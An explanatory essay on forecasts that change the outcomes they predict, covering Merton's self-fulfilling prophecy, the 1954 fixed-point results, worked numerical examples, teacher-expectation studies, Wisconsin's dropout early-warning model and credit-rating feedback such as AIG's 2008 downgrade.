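# Documented cases where published forecasts changed the outcomes they predicted

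## What does it mean for a forecast to change its own outcome?

A forecast changes its own outcome when people act differently because of it and their actions alter the event it predicted. For example, an analyst's prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail, because depositors may read the prediction and withdraw their money. Forecasts of events that people can't influence, such as a comet's return, don't have this effect. Credit ratings, election polls, epidemic projections, central banks' statements about interest rates, and online platforms' predictions about their users can also change the outcomes they predict. The philosopher Karl Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", some economists write of self-altering predictions, and machine-learning researchers prefer the term "performativity".

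A forecast is *public* if people who can affect the outcome can see it, and *private* otherwise, even if it reaches many people with no power over the event. A public forecast is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes the event less likely. These terms describe the direction of the influence, not whether the forecast turns out to be accurate. A warning that raises a bank's chance of failure from 30% to 45% is self-fulfilling even if the bank survives.

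### From forecast to belief, action and outcome

The best-known example of a forecast that changes its own outcome is an invented one from the sociologist Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, the Last National Bank is in good health, with much of its money in forms it can quickly turn into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, longer queues alarm more depositors, and the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have lasted for years. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start and leads to behaviour that makes it true. The prophet can then point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along, which is why Merton wrote of "a reign of error". In a footnote, Merton also described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because people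 who hear it change their behaviour. That idea goes back to Merton's 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action.

Merton's requirement that the belief be false is hard to apply, because often there is no fact beforehand for the belief to get wrong. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and who then get it. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable before the attack, but one can still ask what would have happened if the police had expected calm and held back. Biggs therefore replaces falsity with the condition that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. He also adds a requirement that at least some of the people involved mistake the direction of cause and effect. Depositors in a bank run meet it, because they think they are reacting to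 a failing bank and do not see that they are making it fail. British drivers do not, because they know that they keep to the left because they expect others to. This added requirement helps pick out a kind of social pathology, but it is unnecessary for measuring a forecast's influence, since a forecast can change an outcome whether or not anyone understands how.

Biggs describes a sequence in which someone believes something, acts on the belief, and by acting makes it true. Adding a published forecast at the start gives four steps: forecast, belief, action, and outcome. The sequence fails if any step does not lead to the next.

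- *Between forecast and belief.* People have to hear of the forecast and give it some weight. If they already expected what it predicts, it changes nothing.
- *Between belief and action.* People may hold a belief without its being the reason for what they do. Merton argued that white Americans who thought Black Americans intellectually inferior withheld money for their schooling, and then took the poor results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, correcting it would have opened few schools.
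- *Between action and outcome.* A bank that can borrow enough cash to pay every depositor survives the queue.

The chain can also repeat before the outcome occurs, so a weak initial signal can have a large effect. In a bank run, other depositors see the first withdrawals, conclude that the bank is in trouble, and withdraw their own money. The queue outside the bank in effect becomes a second forecast, which leads still more depositors to withdraw.

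Some forecasts make the predicted event more likely, and others make it less likely. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to two types of people: "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each has reason to withdraw if the rest are withdrawing. Drivers choosing a road are hermits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) also use this example in *Performative Prediction*. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and congest it.

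The distinction does not cover every case, because people also respond to the event itself. Someone who reads that an epidemic is coming may stay at home whatever the neighbours do. The effect on the forecast then depends on whether self-protection makes the event more or less likely. Depositors who withdraw their savings to protect them also weaken the bank, which makes a predicted failure more likely, while people who stay at home to avoid infection also slow the disease, which makes a predicted epidemic less likely.

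An election forecast could plausibly make the predicted result either more or less likely. A candidate's large lead may attract supporters, make them complacent, or rouse the other side. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, cites two votes in 2016 that the favourite lost. Public odds gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day Britain voted on leaving the European Union, and in late October they gave Hillary Clinton an 84% to 90% chance of winning the US presidency. The paper treats these cases as only suggestive and adds that it is often impossible to separate the possible channels. Even "suggestive" may be too strong, because an event with a 75% chance fails to happen one time in four even when the forecast has no effect.

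### Morgenstern's argument and the reply of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this influence made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the argument from his 1928 thesis, written when many of his colleagues hoped that new statistics would let them chart the course of the economy. Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the quantities in the forecast, making it invalid. He held that better theory and statistics could not solve this problem, and that it extended to predictions about social life in general.

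The obvious remedy is for the forecaster to allow for people's reaction to the forecast. But people will react differently to the corrected forecast, so it will need another correction, and this process seems to have no end.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year on election predictions, showed that the chase can have an end. Grunberg and Modigliani worked with market prices, and Simon with voters who drift towards the candidate ahead in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or towards the one behind (the underdog effect). Their reasoning was the same. Write *p* for the published forecast and *R(p)* for the outcome, or the probability of the outcome, that follows when a forecaster publishes *p*. The rule *R* is the *response function*. It condenses the whole chain, repeated rounds included, into a single curve.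 A forecast is correct after publication if

R(p) = p,

and a value of *p* with this property is a *fixed point*. The question is whether one exists.

If a forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes without a break as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will come true after publication. This can be shown on a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It must start on or above the diagonal, which is at zero on the left edge, and end on or below it, because the diagonal is at one on the right edge. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

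The gap R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1, so if it varies continuously, the intermediate value theorem implies that it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1. When a forecast consists of several numbers, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that the three economists used. Their argument requires only that the outcome stay within fixed limits and that the response function be continuous, meaning that a very small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome.

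### Two worked examples

Suppose that a bank has a 0.3 probability of failing if no one publishes anything, and that its response function is

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If an analyst correctly works out the private figure of 0.3 and publishes it, the probability rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 once people read the forecast, so the forecast is no longer right. A published forecast p stays right only if p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6.

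Now take an outbreak that has a 0.9 probability of overwhelming a city's hospitals if there is no warning, with the response function

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

When an epidemiologist publishes a probability of 0.9, frightened people take precautions, and the probability drops to 0.45. The published forecast matches the resulting probability only at the fixed point, where p = 0.9 − 0.5p, so p is again 0.6.

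| Published forecast | Probability that the bank fails | Probability that the outbreak overwhelms hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The number multiplying *p* is the *feedback strength*, which is how much the outcome changes when the published forecast changes by one unit. On a graph, it is the slope of the response function. It is +0.5 for the bank and −0.5 for the outbreak, so raising the published figure by ten percentage points raises the bank's risk by five points and lowers the city's by five. Real response functions may be curved, in which case the feedback strength can vary along the curve.

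At 0.6 both forecasters are exactly right, and both have changed the probability they were forecasting. Publication doubled the bank's risk and cut the city's by a third. If a hundred banks like this one each had a published forecast of 0.6, about sixty would fail and the analyst's record would look perfect, but only about thirty would have failed without the forecasts. The record would look the same if the banks had been weaker to begin with and no depositor had read the forecasts. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that a forecast had no effect on the outcome. Nor does inaccuracy show bad judgement, since the epidemiologist who published 0.9 had the private probability exactly right.

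The accurate forecast does not always have the best consequences. Publishing 0.9 would do more to protect the city than publishing 0.6, the correct figure. To save the bank, publishing any figure below 0.6 is better than publishing the correct one, and publishing nothing is better still. A forecaster whose pay or reputation depends on accuracy has a reason to publish 0.6 in both cases. How the scoring method affects this incentive is a separate question, and it matters a good deal for AI systems trained on their predictive record.

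### What the theorem leaves open

The 1954 result establishes that a correct public forecast exists. To find it, as Palacio-Vera points out, a forecaster needs to know the response function, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief has its own fixed point. Suppose the warning about the bank has only half the expected effect, so that the feedback strength is 0.25. The correct forecast is then 0.4, and publishing 0.6 leads to a probability of 0.45. With the same loss of influence in the outbreak, the correct forecast rises to 0.72, and publishing 0.6 leads to a probability of 0.75. A forecaster who overestimates their influence therefore publishes a forecast that is too high for the bank and too low for the city.

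A forecaster who does not know the response function might reach the fixed point by trial and error, each time publishing the result that followed the previous forecast. For a series of identical banks, this gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, halving the distance from 0.6 at every step. For the outbreaks, it gives 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.6 from alternate sides. The method works here because the feedback strength lies between −1 and 1. If a straight-line response is steeper than that, each forecast lands further from the fixed point than the one before, until the forecasts reach 0 or 1. Machine-learning engineers face a version of this when they retrain a model on data it has already altered. The method also needs many similar cases, because each bank can fail only once.

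Errors can also persist in a 1964 extension of the theory by Rothschild, which Palacio-Vera describes. It used a standard model of farm prices in which growers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect. When the public forecast was perfect, the market price swung in shrinking cycles until it settled, provided certain stability conditions held. When the forecast was imperfect, the price never reached equilibrium. Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more hopeful result for groups with a substantial share of hermits. People in the model revise their expectations after each error, and a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it.

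Continuity can also fail. Suppose a city closes its schools whenever the published probability of an overwhelming outbreak is 0.5 or more, and closing them lowers the probability to 0.2. If the published figure is below 0.5, no one acts and the probability stays at 0.9. Morgenstern's pessimism is justified in this case, because no forecast is correct. Any figure below 0.5 is too low, and any figure of 0.5 or more is too high. On the drawing, the line jumps across the diagonal at 0.5 without touching it.

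The cosmologist John Barrow thought the problem was general. In his book *Impossibility*, he rejected Simon's argument, saying it rested on a false mathematical assumption. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in "Taking it to the limits", his review of the book for *Times Higher Education*, that this missed the point, since Simon had shown that there is no logical reason why a poll's influence must make it inaccurate. Barrow held to his objection in a 1998 letter, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices", and a vote is a choice between separate options.

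Barrow is right about the theorem, but it makes little practical difference for large electorates. Among a million voters, the vote share moves in steps of one millionth. If no single published figure changes more than a handful of votes, some forecast will be correct to within that handful. The objection is stronger when many people react to the same number, or when one official does, as with the schools. Even then, if the official might act at 0.48 or wait until 0.52, the probability of closure rises gradually, so the curve is continuous and again has a fixed point near 0.5. But the curve is very steep there, so a forecaster who misses the fixed point slightly will be badly wrong about the outcome.

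A more serious limit came from within economics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, where a forecast can be correct only in a statistical sense. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 argument refutes the claim that public forecasts always undermine themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that a correct one is available in any particular market. Simon returned to the problem more than forty years later, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

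### When more than one forecast would come true

A continuous curve must meet the diagonal at least once. If it meets the diagonal more than once, there are *multiple equilibria*, meaning that more than one forecast would prove correct if published. Simon's work on elections leads to a striking case in which a pollster publishes a forecast and the vote confirms it, but the winner would have lost if the pollster had published nothing.

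In a hypothetical two-way race, a candidate would get 48% of the vote if no one published a poll, but many voters like to back a winner. If a published forecast gives the candidate 48% or less, support falls to 46%. If it gives 52% or more, support rises to 54%. Between those figures, support rises two points for each additional point in the forecast. So if a pollster publishes 46%, the candidate loses with 46%, and if the pollster publishes 54%, the candidate wins with 54%. Either forecast would look perfectly accurate, and no one could tell from the result alone that the other would also have come true.

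A third fixed point is at exactly 50%, but it is unstable. If a forecaster publishes 51%, the vote comes out at 52%, and if the forecaster then publishes 52% before the next identical contest, the result is 54%. Starting from 49%, the same two steps lead to 46%.

Multiple equilibria require strong positive feedback. Between two fixed points, the outcome rises by as much as the forecast does, so the feedback strength must reach at least 1 somewhere between them. The bank with a constant feedback strength of 0.5 therefore has only one fixed point. A self-defeating forecast can never have more than one fixed point, because a falling curve crosses a rising diagonal at most once.

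Merton's bank probably belongs with the election. It stayed sound as long as depositors believed it was, and failed once enough of them expected it to, so a prediction of either survival or failure could have come true. Palacio-Vera finds the same pattern in groups made up almost entirely of trackers, and concludes that if everyone in such a group believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. In the bank's case, the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge of the accounts.

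## How can anyone show that a forecast caused what followed?

An analyst who predicts that a bank will fail has usually looked at its accounts, so weak accounts may explain both the prediction and the failure. The fact that a forecast came true is therefore not evidence that it influenced the outcome. We also can't infer that a forecast prevented the outcome it predicted just because that outcome didn't happen, since the forecaster may have been wrong from the start.

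It is easy to blame a rumour for a bank failure that had other causes. Biggs reviews research on American bank panics, including the one in Chicago in 1932, where Merton set his story. Runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals, as seems to have happened in 1893. But the banks that failed in the 1930s were already weaker than those that survived, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks.

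### The counterfactual test

Biggs's condition, that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, also serves as a test. Suppose a pupil does well, as the teacher expected. If the pupil would have done worse under a teacher who expected a mediocre result, the expectation helped to fulfil itself. If the pupil would have done just as well, the teacher had only recognised existing talent. For a published forecast, the test is to compare the response function R(p) at two values of p with everything else unchanged, but a forecaster's record shows only what followed the published figure.

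Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that collecting more records of the same kind may not reveal whether a forecast influenced the outcome. Suppose a school summarises each pupil's past work as a number x between 0 and 1, and always publishes p = x as the pupil's chance of passing an exam. The true chance might be x, in which case the forecast has no influence, or 0.5x + 0.5p, in which case the feedback strength is 0.5. Because p always equals x, both rules give the same chance for every pupil, and nobody could tell which is correct even from a million exam results. The rules give different chances only if someone publishes a figure other than x. For a pupil with x = 0.6, a forecast of 0.7 leaves the chance at 0.6 under the first rule and raises it to 0.65 under the second.

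Researchers need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The difference can arise by chance. It can also arise when a forecast sorts pupils into a few categories, because two pupils with nearly identical records can fall on either side of a cutoff and receive different labels.

### Which designs show the most

The table ranks the main designs by how well they can show that a forecast had an effect. Its third column refers to the chain from forecast to belief, action and outcome.

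| Design | Why the forecast differs | What it usually tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers draw lots | Forecast to belief or action in a laboratory; sometimes the whole chain in the field | People may not believe an invented forecast |
| Arbitrary change to a forecast | A cutoff, a new scale or an unusually optimistic forecaster moves the figure | Forecast to action or outcome, with the steps between unseen | The result may hold only for cases near the change |
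| Accident of timing | Some people can see the forecast before they act and others cannot | Forecast to action | The two groups may differ in other ways |
| Statistical control over time | Forecasters expect different things of similar cases | Belief to outcome | The forecaster may know something the data leave out |
| Single case | There is no comparison | No link, even if the story covers all of them | Nobody saw the alternative |

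Moody's made an arbitrary change of this sort in 2010, when it moved American municipal bonds to a different rating scale. By an accident of timing, some French overseas territories used to vote after the mainland's exit polls were out.

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether a belief can change an outcome, but it may be a poor guide to the effect's usual size. For example, doctors can give a painkiller through a drip either openly or without telling the patient. The drug is the same, so any difference in pain comes from the patient's belief. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how convincing the doctors are. Biggs reports that placebos reduced pain by 0.27 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) in ordinary clinical trials, where patients knew they might be getting a dummy, and by 0.85 in experiments where patients were told they were getting an effective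 painkiller. Biggs therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound on what belief can do. Experiments also cannot show how often people hold mistaken beliefs in ordinary life, so statistical studies are better for that.

Many studies end before the outcome is known. Researchers can ask people what they believe within minutes of showing them a forecast, but may have to wait years to see whether a borrower defaults or a pupil graduates. The effect also shrinks between belief and outcome. If a warning convinces half the teachers who read it, and half of those act on it, at most a quarter of the pupils can benefit, so a study needs far more pupils to detect the difference.

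### Invented predictions at Oak School

Schools suit this research because they test pupils regularly and keep the results. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes the best-known experiment. In 1965 the researchers told teachers at an American elementary school they called Oak School that a Harvard test had identified children who were about to spurt ahead intellectually. There was no such test, and the researchers had picked the names at random. A year later they compared gains in IQ.

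| Grade | Children named | Their average IQ gain | Average gain of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 |

Because the names were chosen at random, the children's real promise could not explain the overall difference of 3.8 points, and Rosenthal and Jacobson put the odds of its arising by chance at about 2 in 100. But nearly all of the difference came from 19 children in the first two grades. The fifth-graders gained about 17 points whether or not the researchers had named them, so scores at this school could change a lot for other reasons.

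The experiment covered the forecast and the outcome, but not what happened in between. Rubie-Davies and Hattie note in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (2024) that the researchers never watched the lessons, so they could only suppose that teachers had treated the named children differently. The experiment also tested only high expectations, not low ones.

*Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five named children whose recorded IQs rose by hard-to-believe amounts, from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. Without these five, the difference between the groups disappeared. Dropping the largest gains from only one group is not a fair test, but a result that depends on five children, two of them with starting scores below 20, is fragile.

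Rosenthal and Jacobson reported a failed replication in a footnote. In two middle-class Midwestern schools, the named children had no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the prediction seemed to help boys and hold girls back, the reverse of the pattern at Oak School. They calculated that such a sharp reversal was very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could not explain it. The reversal is at least a good reason to distrust the results for small subgroups in both studies.

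Over the next decade, according to Jussim, about a third of the attempts to demonstrate such an effect succeeded. Critics took this as a sign that the effect was unreliable. Defenders replied that chance alone would produce success only about 5% of the time, though that comparison assumes that failures were as likely to be published as successes. In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin pooled 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30.

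Raudenbush (1984) pooled the experiments and found that the false prediction had less effect the better teachers already knew their pupils when they received it. This would be expected if the prediction works by changing what the teacher believes, since a teacher who has watched a child for months has little reason to rely on a stranger's forecast. Biggs gives an effect of 0.32 standard deviations under the most favourable conditions, with the prediction arriving at the start of the school year. About 63% of the children named would then score above the middle child of the comparison group.

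### Teachers' own expectations

Teachers normally form their own expectations of pupils rather than getting them from psychologists' invented tests. To study these expectations, researchers in Michigan recorded what teachers thought of their pupils, then looked at how the pupils did later, adjusting for earlier results and other differences between them. Madon, Jussim and Eccles (1997) used data of this kind on 98 teachers and 1,539 pupils in sixth-grade mathematics.

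The average effects were modest. Jussim estimates that, across studies with this design, a pupil whose teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations ahead of an otherwise similar pupil. Jussim also estimates that the accuracy of teachers' expectations accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between those expectations and pupils' achievement. Treating the whole link as influence would therefore overstate the influence by a factor of three or four.

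Expectations affected some pupils much more than the average. Madon and colleagues found that they mattered more for low achievers than for high achievers. Biggs reports that among Black pupils in the Michigan data, having the highest expectation rather than the lowest made a difference of 1.35 standard deviations, roughly the step from a C to a B+. The teachers were not biased against these pupils on average, since differences in expectation matched differences in earlier performance. The effects also tended to fade in later years.

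A forecast can also appear to change an outcome when the forecaster is the one measuring it. Teachers' expectations predict the grades they award better than they predict standardised test scores. Jussim attributes this difference to teachers marking in line with what they expect, so that part of the apparent effect on grades comes from how teachers mark rather than how much students learn.

Statistical controls cannot adjust for what no database records, such as a teacher noticing that a child has started to work harder or is having trouble at home. To address this, Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used data from North Carolina, where teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale. Some teachers consistently rate more generously than others. Hill and Jones measured each teacher's optimism from pupils taught in other years, then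 compared the same child's scores under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised scores on the state's multiple-choice tests by about 0.07 standard deviations, and the gain mostly did not last. They also checked whether next year's teacher appeared to affect this year's score, which would have indicated a flaw in the method, and found no such effect. Optimistic teachers may still differ from their colleagues in other ways that help pupils, so expectations may not account for the whole gain.

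Rubie-Davies and Hattie argue that the effects are larger than this. They cite an average of 0.58 standard deviations over nine meta-analyses, which is about the same as the 1978 correlation of 0.30 in different units. They also find gaps of around 0.9 between pupils taught by different types of teacher, such as teachers with high and low expectations for a whole class. But the high-expectation teachers in these studies also spent more time teaching, explained more carefully and asked harder questions. Comparing them with their colleagues therefore measures the effect of good teaching, and it remains unclear how much of that effect comes from belief. The smaller figures are more credible for the effect of an expectation by itself.

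### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System is closer to the forecasts that matter for AI, because a machine-learning model made the predictions. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, and staff could look up the results online. The system ran from 2012 until October 2023, when the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts it was pausing the system to explore other tools. A high-risk label was supposed to be self-defeating, because schools would see it and help the pupil graduate on time.

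Earlier trials of such systems had not followed pupils long enough to show whether this happens. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes one from 2014, in which the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools than in the others, but suspensions and low grades did not differ.

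In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues could follow pupils from eighth grade to graduation. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. These rates show that the forecasts were informative, but not whether they changed any outcomes.

To test whether the label itself affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the cutoff between labels. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A pupil with an estimate of 0.754 was therefore labeled high-risk, and one with 0.756 was labeled moderate. Two such pupils are alike in almost everything except the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cutoff must come from the label. Economists call this a regression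 discontinuity design. The researchers found no sign that anyone had altered scores to move pupils across the cutoff, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or a large benefit. Five points is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. Doubling the width of the band reduced the estimate to 2.4 points, again with an interval that included zero. By a rough calculation, a study would need about four times as many pupils near the cutoff to detect a five-point effect reliably.

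The design also cannot show what the scores did for pupils far below the line, because it measures the label's effect only on borderline pupils. Perdomo and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which found that adding the system's forecasts to the data used to make them did not improve predictions of graduation. But this test works only if the forecasts vary partly at random, and the only such variation came from the department retraining the model each year.

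The scores were also too pessimistic. Among White pupils with an estimated chance of about 0.35, roughly 80% graduated. Successful warnings could produce a gap like this, but the gap is 45 points, and the top of the confidence interval for the warnings' effect at the cutoff is under 12. Most of the gap was probably error in the model, unless the warnings worked far better for pupils at much higher risk.

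The scores may have had no clearer effect because staff learned little from them. A model that used only facts about schools and districts picked out a group almost as much at risk as one that also used individual records: 68% of the pupils it ranked in the bottom 11% graduated, compared with 61% for the fuller model. Counsellors at a struggling school may already have known that many of their pupils might drop out. Neglect of the website does not explain the result, since the main analysis included only districts that logged on at least once a year.

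The link between believing a forecast and acting on it also looks weak. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless someone provides tutoring, money or other help. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. It is therefore impossible to tell whether schools did little for the pupils labelled high-risk or gave them help that did not work.

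## Do credit ratings bring about the defaults they predict?

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to fall behind on its debts. Laws and contracts often tie lenders' decisions to ratings, so lenders have much less freedom than the Wisconsin schools, which were free to ignore dropout warnings. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the rating of companies and governments. Their letter scales run from AAA (Moody's writes Aaa) down to C or D, and each step is a *notch*. Scoring companies turn an individual's borrowing record into a number, the credit score.

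*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) lists three ways in which a downgrade can raise a borrower's costs. Investors may think worse of the borrower and ask for more interest. Regulations may limit how many low-rated bonds certain investors can hold, which forces some to sell. And a loan contract may contain a *rating trigger*, a clause that raises the interest rate, or entitles the lender to collateral or early repayment, once the rating falls below a stated level. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having such triggers. Short-term debt has a similar effect without any clause, because a company that has to borrow again every few months pays an interest rate based on its current rating.

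### Two accurate ratings for one company

Manso's model has two players, a company and a rating agency. The company's cash flow varies at random, and the interest on its debt rises as its rating falls. Its shareholders keep paying that interest while the company is still worth something to them, and default when the cash flow drops to a level they have chosen, the default threshold. The agency can also see the cash flow, and cares only about accuracy. Each grade stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period, so the agency must decide how much cash flow each grade requires.

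The agency and the company's shareholders each have to consider what the other will do. If the agency requires more cash flow for a good grade, the company spends more time with a poor one and pays more interest, so its shareholders let it default sooner. When shareholders are quicker to let the company default, default becomes more likely at every level of cash flow, and the agency has to require more cash flow to keep its grades accurate.

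Together the two choices define a response function, which maps an assumed default threshold to the threshold shareholders would choose if ratings were accurate for the assumed one. An equilibrium is a fixed point, where the two thresholds match, and because the function is increasing, the model can have more than one. Ratings are accurate in every equilibrium, but in what Manso calls the "soft-rating-agency equilibrium" they are high, interest is low and default is unlikely, while in the "tough" equilibrium they are low, interest is high and default is likely.

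Manso's numerical example has only two grades. The company's cash flow tends to return to a normal level of 1. Its after-tax interest is 0.75 with the higher grade and 1.3 with the lower one, so normal cash flow covers the interest only with the higher grade. The company gets that grade if its probability of default is below 20%. Bankruptcy destroys a fifth of its value. The same business has three possible equilibria. In the harsh one, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's value today, and in the lenient one they are close to zero.

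The example depends on earnings returning to normal. If cash flow changes by random percentages with no normal level to return to (a geometric Brownian motion), the model has a single equilibrium, even when interest depends on the rating. It also has a single equilibrium whenever the interest rate is fixed. Rating triggers can therefore create a second equilibrium but don't always do so, and a trigger alone doesn't show that a company is at risk of a self-fulfilling downgrade.

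### The credit cliff

A small piece of bad news can greatly increase a company's risk of default when the company is close to a threshold that triggers higher interest rates. Suppose lenders may raise a company's interest rate if its published risk of default reaches 20%. The risk is 19% at the low rate and 60% at the high rate, so an agency could accurately publish either figure. Then the company loses a contract, which adds two points to the risk at both rates. A forecast of 19% would now be too low, but publishing 21% would let lenders raise the rate, which would push the risk to 62%. The only accurate forecast is 62%, so a two-point shock has more than tripled the company's risk from 19%.

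An accurate forecast still exists here, unlike in the case of the city that closes its schools. This is because the risk jumps up at the trigger instead of down, and an upward jump cannot remove every fixed point. Manso's proof that an equilibrium exists uses this property and does not require a continuous response function.

S&P called this pattern the "credit-cliff dynamic". In December 2001, days after the energy company Enron collapsed with several rating triggers in its contracts, the agency published a report explaining why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso objects that this makes ratings inaccurate, since two otherwise identical companies will default at different times if only one of them has triggers. S&P republished the report in 2004 with a correction accepting that a rating could reflect this vulnerability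 all along.

In 2002, Moody's began testing whether companies could survive if all their rating triggers went off. In Manso's model, failing this test doesn't justify a downgrade. It shows that the company would default in the harsh equilibrium, but the lenient equilibrium may still be possible and just as accurate. Downgrading every company that fails would therefore cause defaults that lenient ratings could have prevented.

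Competition between agencies can also determine which equilibrium occurs. If a contract uses the lower of two ratings, only the harsh equilibrium is possible in the model, because one agency can turn harsh on its own and push the company towards default, which makes its rating more accurate than its lenient rival's. If the contract uses the higher rating, only the lenient equilibrium is possible. Manso cites a check of 50 bank loan contracts with triggers, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

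Manso proposes that the agency collect a small fee from the company for as long as the company survives, which would give the agency a reason to prefer the lenient equilibrium whenever both equilibria produce accurate ratings. Companies already pay for their ratings, and critics blame this for inflated grades. Manso replies that the agency's reputation matters more to it than any one fee, but also cites evidence that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received unduly favourable ratings. The lenient equilibrium is also not always better, because a harsh agency may do some good if the threat of a poor rating stops managers from making bad investments.

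### AIG in September 2008

The insurer American International Group (AIG) is the standard real example of a rating trigger. It had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage-backed securities through contracts called credit default swaps. Many of these contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral if its own rating fell or the securities lost value. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three big agencies downgraded AIG. The company estimated that it needed more than $20 billion at short notice for collateral and related payments, and it could not raise the money from private lenders. The next day the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

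The downgrade almost certainly caused the demand for cash, because the contracts tied one to the other. It is much less certain that the downgrade caused AIG's failure. The company had already handed over billions of dollars in collateral as the securities lost value, and firms that had borrowed securities from it were returning them and asking for their cash back. The agencies downgraded AIG because of these same losses. With its old rating, AIG might have lasted a few more weeks, recovered, or failed on the same day, and there is no way to test which. The predicted default did not happen, because the government stepped in.

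### Ratings that changed when the risk had not

Manso reviews several cases in which bond ratings, or the rules attached to them, changed even though the borrower had not. These cases suggest that more than one of the three channels is real.

- In April 1982 Moody's split its broad grades, so that an A-rated company became A1, A2 or A3. Yields (the annual return that investors demand) moved in the direction that the finer grade implied.
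- When US regulators began to accept ratings from a smaller agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, yields fell for companies that Dominion rated more highly than its rivals did.
- In 2005 Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which the agencies disagreed. Bonds that moved from "high yield" to "investment grade" under the new rule rose in price.

The first case is consistent with a change in investors' beliefs, although the finer grades did give investors new information. The other two are better evidence that rules have an influence, because nobody had reassessed the companies.

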